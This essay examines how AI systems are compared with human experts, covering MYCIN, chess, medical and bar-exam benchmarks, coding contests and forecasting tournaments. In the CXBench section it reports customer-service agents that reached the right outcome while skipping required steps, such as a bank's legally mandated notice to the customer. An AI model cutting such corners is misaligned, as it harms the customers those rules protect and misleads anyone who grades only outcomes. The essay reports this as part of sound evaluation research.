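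Doctors had also done part of the work before MYCIN started. If a summary listed "purpura", a rash of purple spots, a physician had examined the patient and recognised the rash. The Dreyfus model calls such features situational elements, which take experience to recognise. MYCIN only had to make the decision after people had supplied these elements.

The computer scientist John McCarthy agreed that MYCIN's scores matched those of experts, but pointed out how little it could represent. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), he noted that its rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. If a user entered cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of untreated diarrhoea long before then. If a user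 entered a bacterium that was not in the program, MYCIN returned "unrecognized response". It also never compared patients, so it would have been difficult to modify it to learn from experience.

No set of meningitis cases could have revealed the cholera problem. McCarthy did not think the problem made MYCIN useless, since a physician would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea. The 1979 result therefore supports ranking MYCIN's advice on meningitis highly when a doctor describes the patient and checks the answer, but it doesn't support calling MYCIN an expert in infectious disease.

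### The claim that rules lead only to competence

In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus argued that programs relying on rules alone could reach competence at best, the third of the book's five stages. Their earlier magazine article, *Mindless Machines* (1984), made the stronger prediction that no program using rules taken from experts would ever surpass those experts.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus based the prediction on their view that experts recognise familiar situations instead of applying rules. When a programmer asks for rules, the expert can only recite the ones that beginners learn. A computer applies those rules faster and more accurately than a human beginner, so it performs better, but it falls short of the expert because it has no store of actual cases and outcomes. In a later essay, *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, they described such systems as "at best competent".

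Their medical evidence was Internist-I, a program that diagnosed diseases across internal medicine. In a test on 19 patients with 43 confirmed diagnoses, Internist-I missed 18, a team of hospital clinicians missed 15, and a committee of experts missed 8. This fits their claim well, because the program did almost as well as the ordinary clinicians but much worse than the experts. MYCIN did much better against its specialists, most likely because it covered a far narrower field, in which a few hundred rules can include most of what matters. Dreyfus (1998) gave much the same explanation in *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98*, saying that MYCIN succeeded only because its field required no common sense.

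Under that explanation, a rule-following program can do very well in a narrow field, which is a large concession. The explanation also shows that the argument uses "competent" in two senses. One is a stage, defined by how a program like MYCIN works, which no test score could change. The other is a rank, which implies that experts will outscore such programs. MYCIN's result is evidence against that prediction but not a strict test of it, because the Stanford specialists it was compared with had not worked on the program or supplied its rules.

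### Chess

A 1984 chess match seemed to confirm the prediction. David Levy, an international master, had bet £500 in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won the bet. In the 1984 match, he beat Cray Blitz, the computer world champion, 4–0. He said afterwards that a computer victory over the human world champion was much further away than he had thought, and that programmers might make more progress by imitating how masters think.

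IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, only 13 years later, and its designers relied mainly on faster search. Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions a second, while Gobet estimates that a human player examines perhaps ten a minute. Chess programs have since become too strong for any human player to compete with. The essay by Dreyfus and Dreyfus, which dates from about the time of Deep Blue's victory, still described master-level performance as out of reach for programs that follow experts' rules.

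In chess, programs can outperform intuitive experts without being intuitive themselves. An evaluator therefore can't infer that a system will rank below intuitive experts just because it calculates everything step by step.

Other parts of the Dreyfuses' position survive. Deep Blue did not win with rules of thumb from grandmasters alone, so the narrower claim that such rules fail to capture what grandmasters know is still open. A machine's victory also doesn't show how people play. Stuart Dreyfus once had the international master Julio Kaplan add up numbers, read out at about one a second, while playing at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master. Kaplan still won more than he lost, which suggests that he hardly needed conscious calculation. Chess is also unusually well suited to search because its rules are complete, so a program can work out the result of each move even in a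 strange position. MYCIN had no way to try out a treatment and see what would happen to the patient. In fields like medicine, a program can't use search to handle a case its rules don't cover.

### Routine cases and exceptions

An overall score can hide this weakness. In a hypothetical test of 100 cases, the standard rules give the right answer in 90 and the wrong answer in the other ten, which are the exceptions. A program that always applies the rules gets all 90 routine cases right and all ten exceptions wrong. A human expert makes a few mistakes on the routine cases but gets most of the exceptions right.

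| | Routine cases, of 90 | Exceptions, of 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-follower | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Expert | 86 | 7 | 93 |

The totals differ by only 3 percentage points, but the success rates on exceptions differ by 70. Even the order of the totals depends on the mix of cases. Suppose a share *p* of the cases are exceptions and both performers keep the same success rates. The rule-follower then scores 1 − *p*, and the expert scores 0.956(1 − *p*) + 0.7*p*. These scores are equal when *p* is about 0.06, so the rule-follower ranks above the expert on any test with fewer than about six exceptions per hundred cases. Evaluators who collect cases without looking for exceptions could easily end up with such a test.

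The total score is also a poor way to detect the difference between the expert and the rule-follower. They disagree on eleven cases, of which the expert gets seven right and the rule-follower four. Eleven coin tosses would split at least that unevenly more than half the time. Among the exceptions, they disagree on seven cases, and the expert is right on all of them. Seven coin tosses would all land the same way less than 2% of the time. An evaluator who reports only totals would probably conclude that the two are about equally good.

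Evaluators should therefore report results on exceptions separately and include enough exceptions to draw a conclusion from them. They should also decide which cases are exceptions before the test, because afterwards it is tempting to call whatever the program got wrong an exception.

A case that is unusual for people may be routine for a machine, so rarity is not a good enough criterion for identifying exceptions. Tuberculous meningitis was rare enough that several doctors at Stanford got it wrong, but it was routine for MYCIN because the rules covered it. Cholera was an exception for MYCIN, although it is a well-known disease, because the rules did not cover it. The same problem may affect ratings of how unusual each test item is, such as those in the ADeLe scales.

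With MYCIN, an evaluator could read the rules and look for cases that they got wrong. Nobody has a list of rules like this for a neural network, so a practical substitute is to alter cases that the system already gets right. Tuberculosis should become less likely if the patient's headaches lasted a day instead of a week, while changing the patient's name should have no effect on the answer. A system that depends on superficial features of a case will tend to fail one of these checks, even if it answered all the original cases correctly.

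### Networks that learn from examples

A neural network adjusts its internal connections until it produces the right outputs for a large set of examples, without programmers giving it rules for its field. This is closer to how the Dreyfuses thought experts learn, so the premise of their argument about rule-based programs doesn't hold for today's language models. They recognised early on that it didn't hold for neural networks. In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) saw no obvious theoretical reason why networks could not succeed in isolated fields such as chess.

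The Dreyfuses worried about how a network would generalise to new cases. They retold what they called a legend about an early network that the US army trained to spot tanks among trees. The network did well even on pictures it had not seen, but failed completely on photographs taken later. The original pictures with tanks had all been taken on a sunny day and the ones without on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to detect shadows. The legend is not evidence about real networks, but it illustrates their point that two networks can agree on every training case and respond quite differently to new ones. They thought human experts avoid this because similar early instruction shapes what experts later learn from experience in similar ways.

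The evaluator's question then changes from whether the system follows rules to whether what it has learned from examples also works on cases unlike those examples.

### Defining a concept and using it

An exam can test people with a few questions because human misunderstandings are fairly predictable. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will both define and write haiku incorrectly. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models misunderstand concepts in the same way people do.

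"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" treats an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels every possible example as valid or invalid, with *f\** as the correct one. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions chosen so that, among the interpretations people actually hold, only *f\** answers all of them correctly. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the façades of Potemkin villages, if it agrees with *f\** on the keystone but not on every other example. If models can have potemkin understanding, a test that works for people may not work for models.

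The researchers used definitions as keystones, asking seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. They then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly by classifying examples, writing new ones, or editing an example so that it did or did not fit the concept.

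The models failed 40% of the writing tasks and the same share of the editing tasks. Their reported failure rate for classification was 0.55, on a scale where 1 is the rate expected from guessing. A guess is wrong half the time, so about 28% of their answers were wrong. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

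In another test, the models produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then judged their own work in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, but o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, did so in fewer than 2%. o3-mini was much less consistent in a third test, in which models answered new questions related to ones they had already got right, then graded both these answers and deliberately wrong ones. Its grades differed from the expected ones about a third of the time.

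These results show that a correct definition was poor evidence that these models could apply a concept. It is less certain that the failures are as inhuman as the researchers suggest. They argued from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, but their reported rates have no human baseline. Many students can define the sunk cost fallacy and still miss it in a story about a marriage. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates no longer describe current systems. The design is still useful because it tests definition and application separately and measures how often models fail to apply a concept they have defined correctly.

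### Predicting orbits without the law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied a similar question in physics, where the right answer has an exact form. The astronomer Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be from the shape of its orbit. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explains that shape and also applies to problems other than orbits. The researchers asked whether a network that predicts like Kepler has also learned Newton's law.

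Researchers trained a network on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for solar systems it had not seen were almost perfect, with an *R²* (the share of variation that the predictions account for) above 0.9999. They then gave it some examples of the gravitational force on planets and trained it further to predict the rest. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to *m₁m₂/r²*, where *m₁* and *m₂* are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. The researchers took the network's predictions for five samples of solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fit each set. It found five different formulas, all of them nonsense. One was *cos(cos(2.19m₁))*, which doesn't depend on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time when they applied it to a simple model that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

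The network had evidently learned to continue orbits in ways that were of little use for anything else. Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. Networks that nearly always chose legal moves were often wrong about which pieces were on the board, but the incorrect boards tended to allow the same legal moves as the real ones.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to specific design choices. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it started training with no information about which positions were close together. It never learned an accurate map of space, so it could not compute *r*. Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. A network given a long history of positions fitted ellipses,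 as Kepler did. When limited to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of Newton's forces.

This makes it hard to argue that neural networks can, by their nature, learn only superficial patterns. But both the Keplerian and the Newtonian network can predict orbits, which supports the earlier point about scores. An evaluator needs a different task, such as predicting forces, to tell the two apart.

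There is less evidence on large language models. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the path of a planet with the force at ten of 450 points, and asked them to predict the force at the rest. Most of the predictions were poor, but the test used only five solar systems, and the models were not told that the numbers were forces. All three could presumably have stated Newton's law if asked, so they may simply have failed to recognise that it applied.

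Getting the law right does not guarantee good predictions either. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) reports early results from AI agents that investigated simulated universes with altered physical laws. In five universes with an unfamiliar law of drag, the agents' predictions passed every time, but only one agent found the correct exponent. In five with altered gravity, four agents found roughly the right exponent, but only one made accurate long-range predictions. The researchers had completed barely a third of the planned runs, so the rates are unreliable, but some agents clearly predicted well without finding the law, and others did the reverse.

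*TempoBench* (2025), which tests models on abstract rule systems, reports that leading models carried out the steps of a stated system with 75% to 96% accuracy. When they had to identify which conditions had caused an outcome, at most 66% of the conditions they named were correct, however long they reasoned. In most of their mistakes, they named too many conditions. Human beginners make a similar mistake when they can't yet tell which details matter, although the models may make it for other reasons.

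### Memorised and reworded items

Test items that were in a model's training data are the most routine kind, and a high score on them predicts little about performance on new ones. Companies rarely publish their training data, so evaluators often can't identify such items and look instead for indirect signs that an item was included.

One sign of memorisation is that performance falls on newer material. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) gave agents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, an hour and one graphics processor to reproduce the results of published papers. Every agent did worse on more recent papers. The researchers suspect that the training data contained less text about those papers, but they also note that recent work tends to need more computing power, which makes it harder to reproduce in an hour. Worse results on newer papers are therefore only weak evidence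 of memorisation unless the evaluator can show that the old and new tasks are equally difficult.

Rewording avoids this problem because the task stays the same. *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* (2026) examined models that make decisions under company policies. In the original test, models using one answer format had an advantage of 12.4 percentage points in recognising when a case required them to call a software tool. On reworded items the advantage fell to 2.6 points, which could have been chance. The researchers had reworded only some of the items, but on those same items in their original wording the advantage was still 10.5 points, so most of it depended on the wording. A gain of about 22 points from letting the model reason before it answered remained on the reworded items.

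New test items are a stronger check but have a bias of their own. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) tested whether models can give sensible names to code functions they have not seen before. The researchers wrote the unfamiliar functions themselves, and they warn that people who expect a model to fail may unintentionally write harder items. They recommend that someone who doesn't know the hypothesis write the items. They also suggest asking people to name both the familiar and the unfamiliar functions from their behaviour alone. If people find the new items harder too, a drop in the model's score isn't evidence that it memorised the familiar ones.

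### Agents with written procedures

Companies increasingly give language models explicit rules in the form of written procedures for agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools), and these often help. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested agents on 87 tasks with and without procedures prepared by people. Across 18 combinations of model and software, the procedures raised performance by an average of 16.6 percentage points, with gains from 4.1 to 25.7. Concise instructions worked better than exhaustive ones. When agents wrote their own procedures, the benefit disappeared. *SoK* (2026), a review of the field, cites an earlier version of the results in which these procedures lowered performance by 1.3 points on average, while the prepared ones raised it from 24.3% to 40.6%.

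When an agent with a good manual earns an expert grade, the grade partly reflects the quality of the manual. Evaluators should report what written guidance the agent had, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to report the resources available to human participants. A fair comparison would give the agent and the human experts the same guidance, as Yu and colleagues roughly did in 1979 by letting the doctors use textbooks.

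Agents do not always follow the procedures they receive, and many tests would not reveal this. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 120 customer-service tasks in regulated fields such as banking, insurance and healthcare. In one task, a customer asks a bank to dispute a payment. The bank requires written confirmation of the complaint, and under US regulations it must tell the customer this and where to send it. An agent that skips this step can still file the same dispute as one that doesn't.

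The researchers ran seven models on every task and graded the outcome and the process separately. For the process grade, they combined automatic checks, such as checks of the order of events, with a language model that judged the conversation against a checklist.

| Result | Share of 840 runs |
|---|---|
| Right outcome | 69.3% |
| Right outcome, process correct | 13.8% |
| Right outcome, process incorrect | 55.5% |

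In four out of five runs with the right outcome, the agent had broken at least one requirement. Adding the process grade also changed the ranking of the models. The standard was strict, since a single failed checklist item failed the whole run, and a failure in the benchmark is not a legal finding. Even so, the gap is too large to explain by a few harsh judgements.

*SOP-Bench* (2025) tests eleven models on industrial procedures that human experts wrote from real practice, but according to Yu, Zhang and colleagues, it does not explicitly assess whether the agent followed the procedure. That may be reasonable for jobs where the procedure is only a means to the result, but a bank's duty to inform its customers is part of the job itself.

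### Whether an evaluation should grade the process

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether producing the right outputs is enough for understanding. In 1980, John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the person uses the book to match the shapes of the characters and return suitable answers. To those outside, the answers seem to come from a fluent speaker. Searle concluded that following a program is not enough for understanding, because the person follows one and understands no Chinese. A common reply is that the whole system understands Chinese even though the person doesn't. Searle answered that the person could memorise the book and still not understand the language.

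Ned Block made a related argument in 1981 by imagining a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length. It could pass as a person for that long, but it would only look up answers that its programmers had thought of. Block concluded that intelligence depends on both a system's behaviour and how the system produces it.

Nobody could build Block's machine for open conversation. If an interviewer makes 20 remarks and chooses each from only 1,000 possibilities, the table needs 1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ entries, which is more than the number of atoms in the Earth. But a benchmark with 500 fixed questions needs only 500 entries, so the machine would be easy to build if the questions had leaked.

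Many evaluators reply that they should grade what a system can do and ignore how it does it, and some level schemes for AI explicitly adopt this principle. A patient with meningitis needs the right antibiotic, whether or not the prescriber understands illness. *The Problem of Evaluation* says that MYCIN's developers never meant it to imitate human reasoning, although they saw a growing view that expert performance might require more attention to how experts solve problems. Grading a modern system's process is also difficult. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) notes that companies often show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, and that in some models nobody can switch the reasoning off to test its effect.

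The reply is sound if the test covers everything the grade implies. Two systems that would give the same answer in every case are equally useful, and whether only one of them understands is a philosophical question. But a test contains only a sample of cases, and a system's method affects what it will do in the rest. Vafa and colleagues measured how closely the extrapolations of various Othello networks followed the true state of the board, then trained the networks on three new tasks, such as deciding which colour had more pieces. Networks whose extrapolations followed the board more closely generally did better on the new tasks, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97. All the trained networks had scored almost equally well when the researchers measured only whether their moves were legal.

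The difference between understanding and imitation can show up in ordinary results if the evaluator includes exceptions, altered cases or new tasks that depend on the same knowledge. The evaluator does not need a theory of what happens inside the machine. Where the law or an employer sets the steps as well as the result, the evaluator also has to read the record of the work. For example, a bank's final file can be the same whether or not the agent gave the customer the required notice.

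## Exams and contests built to rank people

Exams designed for people rank a candidate using only the candidate's score and the scores of other people, regardless of how the candidate thinks. Examiners first convert raw marks to a common scale, so that scores on a hard paper one year can be compared with scores on an easier one the next. They then calculate the candidate's percentile as 100 × *F(s)*, where *s* is the candidate's score and *F(s)* is the share of the reference group that scored below *s*.

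Because *F* depends entirely on the group, the choice of group can matter more than the score.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of candidates. US law graduates normally have to pass a bar exam before they can practise. GPT-4 took the Uniform Bar Exam, which is half multiple choice and half written, and scored 298 out of 400. Most states that use the exam set the pass mark at 270.

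The organisation that writes the bar exam publishes no percentiles. GPT-4's top-10% figure matches an unofficial chart based on the Illinois exam of February 2019. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and repeat candidates tend to score lower. Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), compared GPT-4 with other groups of candidates and concluded that OpenAI had probably overstated its rank. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reported that he placed GPT-4 around the 68th percentile of July candidates. His other estimates were lower.

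| Reference group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written work |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th–48th | 69th | 15th |

No chart exists for first-time candidates, so Martínez assumed that their scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 287.6. GPT-4 scored 10.4 points above that mean, which he estimated to be the 62nd percentile. That implies a standard deviation of about 34 points, so GPT-4 was only 0.3 standard deviations above the mean.

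Leaving out the people who failed lowers the rank again, by simple arithmetic. If a share *f* of the candidates failed, and GPT-4 outscored all of them, a rank of *p* among everyone becomes

*(p − f)/(1 − f)*

among those who passed. With *p* = 0.62 and *f* = 0.30, the result is 0.46. Martínez gives both 45 and 48 for this group. In the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, he recommends first-time candidates as the most accurate comparison, or people who passed if the aim is to compare GPT-4 with actual lawyers.

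The score was less reliable than it appeared. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice result almost exactly (75.6% correct, compared with 75.7% originally), but found that the prompt mattered. When simply asked to answer each question, GPT-4 got 70.9% right and ranked at the 48th percentile of those who passed. With fuller instructions and sample answers, it got 79.5% right and ranked at the 82nd. The written work was harder to mark, and the lawyers who graded it did not report using a formal marking guide or having the training that bar examiners receive.

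The researchers who had run the simulated exam rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress. Their main finding, that GPT-4 passed, is fairly safe, because only large grading errors could account for a margin of 28 points. The pass mark is also fixed, so passing doesn't depend on who else sat the exam. GPT-4's percentile does depend on the other candidates, many of whom may not try to score far above the pass mark because lawyers gain little professionally from doing so. Schemes that define levels of general AI by percentiles of skilled adults must also choose a reference group.

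Although GPT-4 is now several generations old, the dispute over its bar exam result still shows how a correct score can become a misleading rank, and how a combined rank can hide a weakness. Compared with people who passed, GPT-4 was well above the middle on multiple choice but near the bottom on written work, which is closer to what lawyers do every day.

### Script concordance tests

Medicine has levels of training that nearly everyone in the profession accepts. Students become residents, who are doctors in specialist training, and then attending physicians, who are fully trained and supervise the others. An evaluator who tests people from each group can place a system at one of these levels instead of at a percentile. This works only if the groups' scores rise with training. In the 1979 evaluation of MYCIN, one of the five specialists scored below the resident.

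Medical schools have used script concordance tests for decades to examine how doctors revise a judgement when they learn something new. The candidate reads about a patient and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then receives one more piece of information and has to say how it changes the likelihood of the diagnosis or the case for the treatment. Experienced doctors often disagree about such cases, so the examiners don't set a single correct answer. They give the same question to a panel of experts and award marks by how many panellists chose each answer:

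marks for an answer = panellists who chose it ÷ panellists who chose the most popular answer.

Suppose a patient has chest pain, the possible diagnosis is a blood clot in the lung, and the new information is that one leg is swollen. A panel of ten might divide like this.

| Effect on the likelihood of a clot | Panellists | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| Much less likely | 0 | 0 |
| Less likely | 0 | 0 |
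| No change | 1 | 0.17 |
| More likely | 6 | 1 |
| Much more likely | 3 | 0.5 |

An expert whose answers follow the same distribution as the panel's would average 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.17, or about 0.77. A score of 77% on questions like this one is therefore typical of an expert and does not mean that 23% of the answers were wrong. A candidate who always guessed the panel's most popular answer would score 100% and beat the experts who set the standard.

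In a 2025 NEJM AI paper, Liam McCoy and colleagues turned this format into a benchmark for language models. It has 750 questions from ten datasets covering several countries and specialties. Nine of the datasets were previously unreleased, so models were less likely to have seen their questions during training. The researchers also had results from 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians for comparison.

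The PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, a summary of the study, gives scores for five of the ten models. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%, o1-preview at 58.2%, DeepSeek R1 at 55.5% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview at 52.1%. The models trained to reason at length matched or beat students on several of the exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. All the models scored well below their usual scores on multiple-choice medical exams.

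The ranking is odd because o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 were built for reasoning and GPT-4o was not. An earlier version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, also found o1-preview behind GPT-4o and described this as surprising. McCoy and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to overconfidence. The models chose the ends of the scale too often, and they often changed their judgement when the new information should have made no difference. In the example above, a model that answers "much more likely" reaches the right conclusion but loses half a mark for overstating it.

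This could be a serious clinical fault, because a doctor who overreacts to each new finding will order needless tests and abandon good diagnoses. But it could also come partly from how the models use the words on the scale. "Much more likely" has no fixed meaning, and doctors who trained together may share a habit of reserving it for dramatic findings. A model that hadn't picked up the habit would lose marks even if its estimate of the risk was accurate. An evaluator could separate the two explanations by asking for the probability as a number before and after the new information.

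### o1 in the emergency department

A year later, a study in *Science* placed models from the same family at the top of the scale. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested o1-preview in five experiments on written cases and the full version of o1 on real emergency patients. McCoy worked on both studies, so the disagreement isn't between rival groups of researchers.

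For the emergency experiment, the researchers took the records of 76 randomly selected patients at a large Boston hospital. They cut off each record at three points: when the patient arrived and a nurse judged how urgent the case was (triage), when an emergency doctor saw the patient, and when the hospital admitted the patient to a ward or intensive care. At each point, o1, GPT-4o and two attending physicians listed the most likely diagnoses from the text recorded up to then. Two other attending physicians graded the lists without knowing who or what had written them. The table shows how often a list included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

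| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The blinding worked. When asked to guess whether a list came from a person or a machine, one grader answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%. The two gave the same grade in only 54% of cases. Differences among the four contributors were statistically significant at the first two points but not at admission.

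These are strong results on real, untidy records, but o1 was compared with only two physicians. At the second point, the gap between the two physicians (9.2 percentage points) was nearly as large as the gap between o1 and the better of them (10.6). At admission, o1 identified the diagnosis for only two more patients than Physician 1 did. The experiment shows that o1 outperformed these two doctors at this task, but it is much weaker evidence of how o1 would rank among a hundred attending physicians.

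The written cases had larger human comparison groups, mostly from earlier studies. On five cases about how to manage a patient, o1-preview's median score was 89%, compared with 34% for doctors using ordinary reference material and 41% for doctors who could also use GPT-4. On six diagnostic cases that had never been public, o1-preview scored 97% and doctors with ordinary resources scored 74%, but with so few cases the difference fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.055).

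Brodeur and colleagues also tested o1-preview on 143 published cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, which has long used such cases to challenge its readers. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 78.3% of cases, and its first suggestion was correct in 52%. Because the model might have memorised these famous cases, the researchers compared its results on cases from before and after the end of its training data. Its list included the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

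### Why one model landed on two rungs

Both studies tested o1-preview, which scored below senior residents in one and beat attending physicians on several tasks in the other. Because the model was the same, the difference in results must come from the tests and the people who took them.

Most of the Science experiments reward thoroughness. One used 20 teaching cases and a ten-point scale for how well a doctor writes up their reasoning. o1-preview had a perfect score in 78 of 80 write-ups, compared with 28 of 80 for attending physicians and 16 of 72 for residents. Attending physicians did better than residents, as expected, which is a good sign for the scale. But a language model can easily write a complete explanation every time, while experienced doctors may keep their notes short.

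The researchers also used the same teaching cases to check how many of the diagnoses that could be fatal if missed appeared in each candidate's initial list. o1-preview included a median of 92% of them, but its results were not significantly better than those of GPT-4, the attending physicians or the residents. Its large lead in written reasoning on these cases was therefore not matched by a clear lead in spotting dangerous conditions. There were only 18 lists per group, or 16 for residents, so the comparison might have missed a moderate difference.

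Another Science experiment comes closest to script concordance testing. It compared o1-preview with 553 practitioners who had estimated the probability of a disease before and after a test result. Here o1-preview was only slightly better than GPT-4, although in one case about reduced blood flow to the heart it was well ahead of both GPT-4 and the practitioners. So its advantage shrank when the task was to revise a judgement by the right amount, which fits what McCoy and colleagues found.

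In the probability experiment, however, the reference answers came from an expert panel that had consulted the medical literature, and practitioners' estimates varied widely around them. A script concordance test uses its panel's own answers as the standard. If doctors as a group overestimate what a test result shows, a candidate who follows the literature will gain marks in the probability experiment and lose them in a script concordance test. A low script concordance score is therefore good evidence that a model's judgements differ from those of experienced doctors, but weaker evidence that the model is wrong.

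Both studies used models that companies have since replaced, so neither shows where current models fall on the scale. In April 2026, researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, published a study of 21 models, including some newer ones. Overall scores ranged from 64% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 78% for GPT-5 and Grok 4, and newer models generally did better. Medical Economics reports that the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had full information on the 29 invented patients. However, they failed to produce an appropriate list of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time.

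The researchers concluded that models struggle at the open-ended start of a case. This is compatible with the emergency experiment, in which o1 had its clearest lead over the doctors at triage, when it had the least information. o1 also did worst at triage, scoring 67.1% compared with 81.6% at admission, but the difference was even larger for the doctors. The first study measured how far models fall short of a good answer. Only a comparison with people who also fall short, as in the emergency experiment, supports a rank. A model that fails 80% of the time would rank below residents who fail 10% of the time on the same patients, but above residents who fail 95% of the time.

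### Programming contests

Unlike exams, contests use new questions each time and keep updating the rankings. On Codeforces, a website where people race to solve algorithm problems, a competitor's rating rises or falls after each contest depending on whom they beat, much like an Elo rating in chess. In early 2025, OpenAI reported a rating of about 2,700 for o3, higher than those of more than 99% of the site's human competitors.

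A rating summarises performance on whatever mix of problems the contests contain. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), a benchmark that medallists from programming olympiads helped to build, separates the problems by difficulty and type. In its first results, the best model working without tools solved 53% of the medium problems at the first attempt and none of the hard ones. The models did well on problems that mainly required implementing a known technique correctly, but badly on those that required an original observation or working through many special cases. Two competitors with the same rating can therefore have quite different strengths, and a company choosing which to hire or deploy would need to know which problems each one solved.

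Those figures are out of date. In September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the main university programming contest, and the best human team solved 11. This contest is therefore saturated for the strongest systems.

### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting is a particularly good test of AI systems because nobody knows the answers when the questions appear, so no model can have memorised them. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs regular tournaments in which AI systems and professional forecasters give probabilities for the same future events. A typical question from spring 2026 was whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March.

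On a yes-or-no question, a side that gave probability *p* to what actually happened gets a head-to-head score of 100 × ln(*p/q*) against a side that gave it *q*. If a bot gives an event an 80% chance and a Pro gives it 70%, the bot gains 13 points when the event happens. When it doesn't, the relevant probabilities are 20% and 30%, and the bot loses 41. Overconfident forecasts therefore lose heavily, and the score depends on events instead of a panel's opinion.

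Metaculus compares a team of ten Pros with a team of ten bots. It chooses the bots by their results on other questions, so a bot can't make the team through lucky guesses on the questions that count. It also hides the Pros' forecasts to stop the bots from copying them. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for all six seasons so far.

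| Season | Bot team's average score per question | Clear win for the Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots improved greatly between mid-2025 and spring 2026. The latest gap is only 0.26 points. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time (*p* = 0.935). That doesn't prove the teams are equally good. In spring 2026, the 95% confidence interval for the bots' score ran from −4.87 to 2.37, or 3.62 points either side of the average, so it was compatible with a noticeable lead for either team. The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. To narrow it to 1.25 points either side, which would make the Pros' spring lead just detectable, Metaculus would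 have needed about 99 × (3.62/1.25)² ≈ 830 questions instead of 99.

The result also depends on which bots are in the team. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament would have lost heavily, with a score of −12.08. In spring, the teams were almost level, but nine of the ten Pros individually beat every bot, compared with four in the summer.

Even how points are added up can move a competitor several places. Metaculus ranks individuals by total score to reward those who answer many questions. In spring, a bot called Preseen-Chestnut had the fifth-best average score among the top 20 individuals, including Pros, but it placed 15th because it forecast on only 71 of the 99 questions. Its average might have fallen if it had answered the rest.

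The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest, open to the public and bots. An AI system won it for the first time in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). A year earlier, a bot from the company Mantic came eighth out of 549, the first bot to reach the top ten. Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025) quotes a news report in which Wilson urged caution about that result because the contest had only 60 questions and most contestants were amateurs.

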